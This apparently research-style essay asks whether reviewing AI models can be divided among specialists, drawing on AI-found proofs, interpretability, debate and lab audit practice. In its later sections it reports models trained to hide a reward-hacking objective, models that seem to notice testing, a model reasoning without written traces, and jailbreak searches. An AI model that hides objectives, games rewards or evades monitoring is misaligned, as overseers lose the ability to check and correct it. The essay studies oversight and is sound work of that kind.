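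### Simpler proofs within days

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was a harder test because its argument was long. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions. Each condition gives a value for each of three variables, and at least one of the three must have its given value. There are 2ⁿ ways to set the variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every method of solving the puzzle needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed number c above zero. Many other results in computer science relied on this hypothesis.

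Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found a faster method on 16 October, with no human input. OpenAI released its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October, and Anthropic's paper followed on the 27th, both with Lean proofs. By the 28th, when Fortnow wrote *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, giving up the best possible speed to make the argument easier to follow. Bernardo Subercaseaux had also noticed a further consequence for the theory of computation.

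Simpler versions of the argument continued to appear. On 21 November, a blogger with a doctorate in physics outlined it for a wider audience in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026). A week later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who describe it as elementary and self-contained.

People don't need a long fixed time to understand every AI result. Within two days of OpenAI's release, O'Donnell and Kintali had each understood the argument well enough to decide what could be removed from it, whereas Perelman's readers had needed more than three years. O'Donnell and Kintali worked separately, so the speed wasn't due to one exceptional person.

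AI may have shortened the work too. Mazor and Pass say that the main ideas of their proof are their own, but that ChatGPT was invaluable for exploring definitions and approaches. Fortnow mentions that a reader stuck on a step can now ask an AI for help, when before they might have had to write to the author. This counts against the serial argument's assumption that AI tools cannot shorten the chain of steps that leads to understanding.

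Mathematicians also built on other AI-found proofs in 2026. OpenAI's model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, and Gizmodo reported that Sawin, one of nine outside mathematicians who commented on the proof, quickly wrote a paper improving it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes how Liam Price used a model to solve another Erdős problem that spring. Two people turned the solution into a readable proof, and a group of eight then expanded it into a paper. The key idea also gave a cleaner proof of a different conjecture.

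These cases may not be typical. The refutation overturned a belief that a whole field relied on, so the best people in that field set aside other work to read it. On 6 October OpenAI had released 712 papers at once, and most of them can't have had such readers. If each paper took an expert a week to read, one person would need nearly 14 years to read them all. A hundred experts could do it in about seven weeks, if every paper had a suitable expert. This is a throughput problem, so more people can help, but the few who can read a particular paper may have several others waiting.

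Some AI proofs are also hard to follow even for the experts best placed to understand them. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an AI proof that extended Yuen's own 2016 theorem. Yuen presumed the proof was correct, because there was supposedly a Lean version, but expected to need some time to digest it. *Even more on AI and math* describes a similar problem with an AI solution to one of its writer's own open questions. The solution was well written on the surface but gave little intuition, and it continued through complications where most people would have stopped to look for an easier way.

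Even the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was not fully understood at first. On the page where Anthropic posted its paper, the entry for human understanding is "some parts". OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) calls the company's manuscripts a form of raw research data. OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who organise groups to understand the new results. The shepherds for the refutation, who agreed to verify and study the proof, were Ryan Williams and the two people who had proposed the hypothesis, Impagliazzo and Paturi.

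### The Fields medallists' objection

On 11 September 2026, about six weeks before the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao posted on his blog. They accepted that AI could solve major open problems, but objected that AI companies were treating solutions as the goal, when mathematicians had valued them as signs of new understanding. A famous solution used to start a long process of talks, discussion and simplification, which might end in a textbook that a student could follow. They feared that mass-producing true-or-false answers would damage this process, and that ideas from AI would "never become fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them.

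Thurston had seen something similar happen without AI. As a young man he proved theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, so quickly that he had no time to write them all up. Other mathematicians began advising students to stay away because he was "cleaning out" the subject. Within a few years most people had left, although plenty of interesting questions remained. By 1994 he thought that few mathematicians understood the subject as well as people had when it was flourishing. Understanding of a field can therefore decline even as its theorems accumulate, if the people who would have studied it leave.

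More than 7,000 people had signed the statement within a week. Proofs and Prompts published two of the replies in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, answered that mathematicians have long built on theorems they haven't fully understood. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, runs to thousands of pages written by many people over decades, more than any individual can absorb. In his view, a formally verified proof from a machine is another result to build on, and interpreting it may take many people. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed with the medallists about understanding but thought they were blaming the wrong party. He argued that universities and journals have for years rewarded people for producing papers, and that AI has become very good at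 producing them.

Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, explained his refusal in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026). He wrote that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems, and that he didn't want to tell the second group they were wrong.

Oversight of AI is closer to the second group's work, because a laboratory wants to understand a model mainly to decide what to do with it. If reviewers could get a certified answer to "will this model do serious harm?", most people would accept it without the explanation, much as an engineer uses a theorem without reading the proof.

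### Why a model is harder to check than a theorem

Proof assistants can't check a claim like "this model is safe" because they need an exact statement, such as "this map has a constant Jacobian determinant and is not reversible" or "this algorithm solves 3-SAT in so many steps".

Engineers use formal proofs for safety. In 2009 an Australian team proved that the seL4 kernel, the core of a small operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. A laboratory could try to prove similar things about the software around a model, for example that a program running inside a sealed test environment cannot reach the internet. Such a proof would be well worth having, and with AI it would presumably take much less work than in 2009.

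Stating what the model itself should never do is much harder. Suppose a laboratory wants to prove that a model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. The laboratory has to define "help" in terms of the model's input and output text. It could list 500 forbidden phrases and prove that the model never produces them, but the model might give the same advice in other words. A better definition would have to cover advice that is harmless when given to a student but dangerous when given to an expert who lacks one detail. Writing that definition would take much of the understanding that the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

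Even an exact statement can differ from the one people have in mind. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's Lean proof about 3-SAT establishes a slightly slower algorithm than the paper describes. Either version refutes the hypothesis, so the difference is harmless here, but someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would not have known about it. A similar difference in a safety proof could leave the intended safety claim unproven.

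The blueprint method has the same difficulty. Strangers could divide up the work of the Equational Theories Project because every question was stated exactly in advance and every answer was final. Some questions about a model come close to this, such as whether it can break into a given test server, and specialists can work on those separately. But if one reviewer reports that a model "seems to notice when it is being tested", a second reviewer has to ask what the first one meant before building on it.

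How quickly people digested the 2026 proofs is also only a partial guide to how quickly they could understand a model. O'Donnell and Kintali started from a written argument that contained every step, and they knew that its conclusion was true. If they had simplified too far, the new proof would have failed at a specific step, which they or their readers could have found. A model's developers have its internal numbers, but no argument that leads from those numbers to its behaviour. Reviewers can test a simplified account of why a model misbehaves by making predictions, but a run of correct predictions may mean only that they haven't yet tried a case where the account is wrong.

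## Can the oversight of an AI system be divided among specialists?

Splitting a review among specialists saves time only if each can work on one part without constantly asking what is happening in the others. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called systems that allow this "nearly decomposable" in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Their components interact strongly within each part but only weakly across parts.

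One of his examples was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If some cubicles start out hotter than others, the temperature evens out fairly quickly within each room and much more slowly between rooms. For the first few hours, someone can predict a cubicle's temperature by looking only at the room it is in. Over several days, the other rooms matter too, but only through their average temperatures. Specialists reviewing a system like this could work separately for a while and then swap short summaries.

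The links between parts are weak but not zero. If a link between two parts has a thousandth of the effect of a link within one part, a specialist can safely ignore ten links between parts, but not ten thousand that all act in the same direction.

David Parnas, a software engineer, studied how much people need to know about the rest of a program to work on one part. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) compares two designs for a small program that makes an index. In the first, each module carries out one step of the job, and all the modules rely on the same way of storing text in memory. In the second, each module hides one decision from the rest, so only one programmer has to know how the program stores its text. Changing the storage would mean rewriting every module in the first design but only one in the second. Parnas pointed out that both designs could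 end up as the same running program, even though programmers using the second needed to know less about each other's parts.

To divide the oversight of a system, specialists need its parts to interact weakly, through interfaces they know. An AI model is harder to divide this way than the software around it, much of which engineers designed to meet this condition. For example, a monitor takes in an agent's log and outputs a score, and its reviewer doesn't need to know how the company built the test environment.

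### Reading a model neuron by neuron

A language model contains layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern and adds something to a shared list of numbers that all later layers can read. This resembles Parnas's first design, where every module used the same storage, except that nobody chose the model's storage format or wrote it down.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to understand models through their components. Anthropic (2023) hoped that knowing what each component does and how the components interact would let people reason about a whole network. Neurons looked like the wrong components because many responded to several unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Most researchers therefore trained a second model to untangle the first, and studied the second model.

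In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the tangle of jobs within neurons was mostly an illusion. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and the paper counts each direction as a "pole". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the new claim a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

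If he is right, describing neurons is a job that people could divide almost perfectly. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles. At a minute per pole, one person would need about 27 working years to describe them all, and a thousand people would need about seven working days. AI agents could presumably do most of the work. Between 65,000 and 130,000 poles would still have no explanation, and nobody would have looked at the model's attention mechanism, which carries information from one word to another.

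*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports much of this. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so the shared list of numbers may have a fairly stable format after all. That would help specialists a lot by giving them something like a known interface.

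A correct description of a neuron can still mislead. One neuron in the model adds the name "John" when the model is asked about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper or about the author of the fourth Gospel. A specialist in hacking and a specialist in religion could each correctly describe what the neuron does in their own field but miss what it does in the other.

The bigger difficulty is the number of neurons that work together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) switched off the least active neurons in 23 open models until their predictions became 2.9 per cent worse. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9 per cent of its neurons for each token, or about 14,000. The largest had to keep only 21.5 per cent, but because it has 36 times as many neurons, that was about 286,000.

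If each of those 286,000 neurons had an accurate ten-word description, reading the descriptions for a single token would take about 200 hours at the usual 238 words a minute. That figure overstates the problem, because a reviewer usually wants to explain one feature of a model's behaviour, such as why it refused a request, and that may depend on far fewer neurons. inneratom-ai credits earlier work by the research group Transluce with showing that small circuits of neurons can account for particular behaviours.

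Meanwhile, the teams that had tried longest to explain whole models were changing direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components. A complete account has proved difficult, it says, and the team now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

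Cammarata and Lindsey don't really contradict each other, because a person can know what nearly every neuron does and still not know what the model will do, much as someone can know every word in a contract and not see what it commits them to. Labels can also be useful without a complete account of the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in deliberately altered models. They also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about hacking, and concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A specialist who only asked these models questions could have reported that the knowledge was gone.

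### Splitting a judgment into small questions

Another approach is to divide the thinking about a model rather than the model itself. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, proposed that a person could break a hard question into easier ones and pass these to other people, who could break them up again. Each person would see only their own question and the answers to any they had passed on. Ought, a research nonprofit, called this factored cognition and set out to test it.

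The main appeal of dividing oversight is that it could save time. Suppose one person splits a question into five smaller ones and passes each to a different person, who does the same, until there are five levels of people, with 625 at the bottom. If each person spends 15 minutes, the group of 781 does about 195 hours of work. But people on the same level can work at the same time, so the answer could be ready in 75 minutes. If oversight worked like this, a question that needed five times as much work would take only another 15 minutes.

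Specialists can divide up a question about an AI system only if it can still be answered after it is split, and there are reasons to doubt that every question can. People usually understand a system by building a mental model of it over weeks, and nobody in this arrangement has that long. Whoever splits the question also needs to know roughly what the answer depends on, which may be the hardest part when the AI model is unfamiliar.

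Ought began with relay programming, in which each programmer worked on a puzzle for about ten minutes, then handed the code and some notes to a successor who knew nothing else about it. Some relays reached a correct answer and others stalled. The trials tested whether people can pass on their thinking in notes. They couldn't have shown a gain in speed, because the programmers worked one after another.

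*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes a later experiment that was closer to oversight. Ought's researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged whether a single step of an argument was sound, without seeing the review or the other steps. The group could tell some good arguments from bad ones, because arguments for false claims tended to contain at least one implausible step. But participants disagreed a lot about individual steps, and the researchers called the method brittle even for arguments only a few steps long.

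If people wrongly reject a sound step 10 per cent of the time, and an argument is rejected if any of its steps is, they will reject 41 per cent of sound five-step arguments and 88 per cent of sound twenty-step ones. Having several people vote on each step wouldn't help much if the step was ambiguous without the rest of the argument, since they would all lack the same information.

Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried something similar with books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained a model to summarise short passages, then to summarise the summaries, and so on up to the whole book, which let people judge each stage without reading the book. The results were sensible, and about 5 per cent matched the quality of summaries by people who had read the book, but many of the others read like a list of events. The model is very old and a current one would do far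 better, but the method may still miss a theme that runs through a novel if it isn't prominent enough in any one passage to get into that passage's summary.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the mistake

Checking every step of a long argument takes a lot of work, so in 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. One makes a case, the other picks its weakest step, and they argue about that step until the question is small enough for the judge to settle. The judge follows only one path through the argument. This works if the honest debater can always find the faulty step.

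Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020) that oversight sometimes can't be divided among specialists. In their trials, a dishonest debater could produce a long argument in which every step looked plausible. The honest debater might be sure the argument contained a mistake but not know where it was.

Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it. It splits the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and says of each, "there is no divisor in this range." An honest opponent has run a quick test which shows that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a divisor, and finding one could take an enormous amount of computing. So the opponent can't say which of the 1,000 statements is false. If it picks one at random, it will almost certainly pick a true one and lose. In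 this case the opponent could show the judge the test, but Barnes and Christiano were worried about questions for which there is no such test.

The judge can't reject every argument of this kind either, because many sound arguments are also long and have no single step that proves the point. Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem, because a thousand specialists could each check one range in parallel and all report finding nothing wrong.

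*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, changes the rules so that nobody has to find the mistake. One AI, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then challenges one of these estimates as too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. If the prover doesn't know where the mistake is either, it can't tell which estimates are wrong, so it can't reliably win by challenging them.

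In the example, the estimator would reasonably give each range a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no divisor. But the prover's conclusion holds only if every chance is 100 per cent, so moving each estimate by a tenth of a percentage point overturns it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if small changes like this leave its conclusion roughly unchanged. They prove that under certain stability assumptions, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent.

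That is a real advance, but it relies on true answers having stable arguments, and it isn't obvious that they always do. The conclusion that an AI model is safe, for example, might depend on many small probabilities. People also have to judge the smallest claims reliably, which Ought's participants had trouble doing.

The best-known experiments tested ordinary debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. So people can reach good judgments about material they haven't seen if someone points them to the right part. But the debaters could settle many of these questions by quoting a sentence or two, which isn't possible with an obfuscated argument.

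### How laboratories divide the work now

In practice, laboratories mostly divide a review by subject. The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on its tests of the model, is typical. It had separate assessments of dangerous weapons knowledge, hacking, autonomy, alignment, cheating on tasks and the model's own welfare. Outsiders did some of the work. Apollo Research tested for scheming, Eleos AI Research looked at welfare, and government institutes in the US and UK ran their own tests. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the chief executive and one other officer made the final decision.

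Apollo had tested an early version and advised against releasing it, even inside the company. Anthropic concluded that it had largely fixed the underlying problem in later versions, and released one of those. Somebody still had to decide how far the specialists' finding applied to a model they hadn't tested, which is a common difficulty when a review runs in parallel with development.

Findings on one subject can also change how far the others can be trusted. Lindsey cites the November 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anyone who had judged the model's honesty by reading its written reasoning would want to know this before signing off, but might not hear about it if each team delivered its chapter separately.

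Searching for jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, is much easier to divide. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a scheme that paid outsiders for finding them and attracted hundreds of participants, who had little need to talk to one another. Anthropic then set out to build an automated system that would find at least as much as all the participants combined. It compared the system with schemes it had run between April and September 2026, and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early.

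### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 28 person-weeks over eleven weeks. The work included about fifteen interviews.

Anthropic gave the team a great deal to combine. METR's list, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes data on both stages of training, computing power, the scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models itself or asking to, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

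METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. One index of model capabilities gave 1.9. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestion that the 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

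These differences mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress has to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI was contributing much, and that AI has to be a plausible cause. People who had seen much of the same evidence described it quite differently:

- Anthropic's public risk report in August, according to Brinsa, described the speedup as significant but put it below a factor of two.
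- The private version of that report, Brinsa writes, put the central estimate just under two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two.
- From figures in the private report, METR worked out that one indicator implied 1.97.
- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
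- Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't on the project and hadn't seen the redacted parts, thought that the threshold "has already been crossed."
- Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

A bigger team could have held the interviews sooner and tried more ways of analysing the scores, but it might not have settled this. METR already had a wide range of answers, and another ten analyses might only have filled in the gaps between them. It needed a reason to trust one analysis over another, and finding one takes somebody who knows how the tests, the models and the company's records fit together. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to messier work, and more analysts with the same data would have had the same problem.

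A second team can be very useful for criticising someone else's argument. In May, METR (2026) judged that the matching section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. METR didn't have to redo Anthropic's research to see this. Anthropic says it plans to bring in outside evaluators and give them access comparable to what its internal risk teams have. Several organisations could criticise the same report at once, though somebody would then have to deal with their disagreements.

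### Four teams and one hidden objective

When people review a real model, nobody knows the right answer. Samuel Marks and colleagues avoided this problem in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by training a model to have a known hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the system that rates AI answers during training. They first taught the model about a list of supposed flaws in that system, then trained it to exploit some of them. One supposed flaw was that the system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The model also exploited other flaws on the list that it hadn't been trained to exploit.

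Four teams who hadn't been told the model's objective had three days to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not.

With only four teams, it is hard to be sure why three succeeded, but access seems to have mattered more than the number of people. The three successful teams also duplicated much of each other's work, and a laboratory that wanted the answer quickly might have done better to combine them. But the duplication gave some confidence in the result, since three teams are unlikely to have arrived at the same wrong explanation independently.

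The hidden objective is a good example of a whole-system property. A reviewer who tested only recipes would have reported too much chocolate, and one who tested only computer code would have reported an odd way of naming variables, another of the flaws. Both reports would have been accurate but unremarkable. To find the objective, someone had to see both flaws and ask how they were connected.

Anthropic later gave similar puzzles to AI agents in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). Under realistic conditions, a single agent found the root of the problem 13 per cent of the time. When another agent collected the findings of many separate investigations and drew its own conclusion, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Four independent attempts at 13 per cent would do about as well by the fault-finding formula, provided that somebody could always recognise the right answer.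 Adding investigators therefore helped a lot, and would probably have helped more if it had been easier to tell which of them was right.

### Which tasks people can share

These cases suggest a rough way to sort the work in a review. The boundaries are a matter of judgment, and the entries assume that reviewers have good access and reasonable tools.

| Task | Can people divide it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
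| Searching for jailbreaks | Readily | One success is enough, and others can confirm it |
| Running tests with fixed questions and pass marks | Readily | No test has to wait for another's result |
| Reading logs for misconduct by single agents | Readily | Each log makes sense without the others |
| Describing individual neurons | Readily | Most seem to have one main job |
| Judging a written safety argument | At a cost | People who see one step disagree about it, and the mistake may not lie in any one step |
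| Searching for a hidden objective | At a cost | Teams repeat work, and the clues may lie in different subjects |
| Reading logs for coordination between agents | At a cost | The evidence is in several logs at once |
| Following up an unfamiliar behaviour | Only among a few | Each result decides the next experiment |
| Judging what all the findings mean together | Only among a few | Whoever does it has to know how each finding affects the others |
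| Deciding how to divide the review | Only among a few | Nobody can assign a question that nobody has thought of |

Organisation makes the most difference for tasks that people can divide only by doing extra work. A company could ask the specialists to read one another's drafts, or have two people cover each pair of neighbouring subjects. Both take time away from the specialists' own work, but if the company skips them, it may end up with ten good chapters and no account of how their subjects connect.

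Tasks can move up the table. Describing neurons would have been near the bottom in 2023, when researchers could make sense of so few of them. Following up a strange behaviour can also move up once somebody has turned it into a standard test.

Work that has to be done by a few people can still be quick. Deciding how to divide the review of a model much like the last one might take an afternoon. But if the model does something new, the people in charge may have to investigate for weeks before they know which specialists to ask.

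## How would a serial limit on understanding affect the pace of AI development?

A few weeks of review that can't be divided might hardly slow a company, or might limit the pace of all its work. The effect depends on how often new models appear and what has to wait for the review.

Suppose a small group needs two weeks to decide which questions to ask about a model. The tests then take 60 person-weeks, and anyone can do any of them in any order. Combining the results takes one more week. With n people, the review lasts 3 + 60/n weeks. Ten people finish in nine weeks and sixty in four, but adding more people can never bring the total below three.

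### When new models arrive every two weeks

Suppose the laboratory produces a new model every two weeks. Thirty testers, plus a few people to frame the questions and combine the results, could keep up indefinitely, because they would finish each batch of tests in two weeks, just as the next was ready. The laboratory would complete 26 reviews a year, each lasting five weeks, so its throughput would look excellent.

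The reviews would overlap, however. When the first ends in week five, the reviews of the models from weeks two and four have begun, and their reviewers chose their questions without knowing what the first review found. If it found that the model could recognise tests, the later teams might have to throw out some of their work. With sixty testers, the first review ends in week four, soon enough to inform the third review but not the start of the second. Even a three-week review would end a week after the second one began.

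The laboratory could instead finish reviewing each model before starting the next. If each model takes two weeks to make, the pace depends on how long the review takes, as follows.

| Testers | Length of review | Models a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 weeks | 4.7 |
| 30 | 5 weeks | 7.4 |
| 60 | 4 weeks | 8.7 |
| Unlimited | 3 weeks | 10.4 |

In this example, hiring fifty more testers nearly doubles the pace, but after that even unlimited hiring adds less than two models a year. Development would remain well under half its original speed.

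### What has to wait for the review

Most current proposals would stop less than that. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026) suggests a minimum period of safety testing before a company may use a new model internally for anything else. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to find, such as misbehaviour by swarms of agents or over very long tasks. The company could keep training the model during this period. Wang decided against also blocking the next round of training, partly because that would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

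In the invented example, nobody could finish a review in 10 days, but ten people could comfortably do it in 90. A legal minimum review period therefore isn't much use unless it is longer than the serial part of the review, which will vary in length from model to model.

Amodei has proposed a similar waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, waiting 60 days each time delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and waiting 14 days, as Anthropic has committed to do, delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

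*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's own projections. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The projections generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same underlying model, so they don't really confirm each other.

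Which work a company pauses can matter more than how long the pause lasts. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lifland's group estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Other research continued during the six weeks, and much of it will presumably speed up later work. Serial tasks need calendar time, and the people working on alignment and security still got six more weeks of it before the next model existed.

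If understanding a model takes two months and cannot be sped up, the effect on AI progress depends on what has to wait. Delaying only the newest model might set progress back by a few months in total, while delaying all work on its successor until that model is understood might slow progress to a fraction of its former speed.

### Familiar models and new designs

The serial part of a review is shorter for a familiar model than for a new design, because reviewers can reuse most of their questions. In all these versions of the invented example, the tests take 60 person-weeks.

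| Model | Framing the questions | Combining the results | Ten people | Sixty people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close successor | 2 days | 3 days | 7 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Original example | 2 weeks | 1 week | 9 weeks | 4 weeks |
| New design | 6 weeks | 3 weeks | 15 weeks | 10 weeks |

Sixty people can finish reviewing a close successor just as the next model arrives, so each review can use everything the last one found. But having six times the staff shortens the review of the new design by only a third.

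A laboratory could therefore develop models much faster by making a series of similar ones than by changing the design each time, even if it had to understand every one. The risk is that a model may be less familiar than it looks. Mythos 5.2 came from a familiar line of models, but reviewers could have missed a lot if they had kept relying on its written reasoning.

### Learning how to make models safe

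Reviewers can find that a model is dangerous without learning how to build a safe one. Working out how to build a safe one may have a much longer serial part than finding the danger.

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, set out a simple model of a serial limit. In his model, learning how to align a human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into pieces that take one person five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thought it more realistic that 1,800 people would need ten years, with a tenth of them doing the work correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years form four pieces that take 25 years each and can't be finished sooner by anyone.

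The long pieces are only a tenth of the work, but they determine when all of it is finished. They take 25 years even with four people working on them at the same time. Another 36 people could do all 180 short pieces in those 25 years, so adding a forty-first researcher would not finish the work any sooner.

Soares was arguing against people who justify advancing AI capabilities by saying that their work helps alignment even more. If human-level AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time for the long pieces. Research that brings human-level AI two years closer is then fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the short ones. He also wasn't reassured by the idea that thousands of talented people would take up alignment once dangerous AI was close, since they would add many researcher-years but have only a few calendar years to work.

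He expected long stretches of serial work because of his reading of the history of science. Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each seem to have needed one person to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. Some fields have also had to wait for students who grew up with a flawed theory and so knew it well enough to replace it. If alignment has to go through that cycle three times, five years won't be enough, however many people join.

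Soares did not think that all work on AI was serial. His clearest example of work that people could divide was studying the first artificial minds. He thought that enough researchers might come to understand those minds fairly well if the minds were comprehensible and the tools were good. He doubted that this would happen in practice, but someone can accept his argument and still think that reviewing a model is mostly parallel work. In that case, a laboratory with enough reviewers could finish each review in a few weeks and still be decades away from knowing how to fix the problems it found.

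### Do alignment researchers stack?

Soares also observed that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many highly skilled researchers don't finish the work in about a quarter of the time. Each new person with the drive to lead research seemed to start in a new direction. He saw no synergy between Eliezer Yudkowsky's and Paul Christiano's programmes, and thought that adding John Wentworth, Adam Shimi or Vanessa Kosoy did not speed up the others. Assistants and good support might make one of these people twice as fast. Soares had tried several ways of getting research leaders to work in the same direction, and all had failed.

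If each of these programmes would take exactly 30 years to succeed, starting more of them would not produce a solution any sooner. Soares called this a crappy toy model and accepted that real programmes would take different amounts of time, so extra people help at least a little.

Running independent programmes in parallel could greatly shorten the wait for a first success, but the benefit depends on how early a programme can succeed. Suppose each programme takes 30 years on average and has the same chance of succeeding in each year it runs. The expected wait for the first success among n programmes is then 30/n years, or three years for ten programmes, the same as if their efforts had added together perfectly. But it seems implausible that a programme could succeed in its first month. If each needs at least 20 years, and a further 10 on average, ten programmes cut the expected wait only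 from 30 years to 21, and a thousand cut it to just over 20.

Independent attempts also make it more likely that anybody succeeds, which may matter more if most directions fail. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of working and their failures are unrelated, fifty of them have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Kitcher's point about the chemists was the same. It can be good for researchers to disagree while nobody knows which approach is right, and Soares himself thought the spread was healthy.

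A bigger weakness is that Soares made up the lengths of the pieces to illustrate the argument. Nobody has measured them, and it's not clear how anybody could before the work is done. If the four long pieces took five years each, the whole problem would look like a large engineering project. General relativity and Grothendieck's geometry are also famous partly because they were unusual. And AI tools may now shorten this kind of work. Mathematicians needed only days to simplify an AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Perhaps AI could do much of the conceptual work on alignment too, though people would then have to decide whether to trust its answer.

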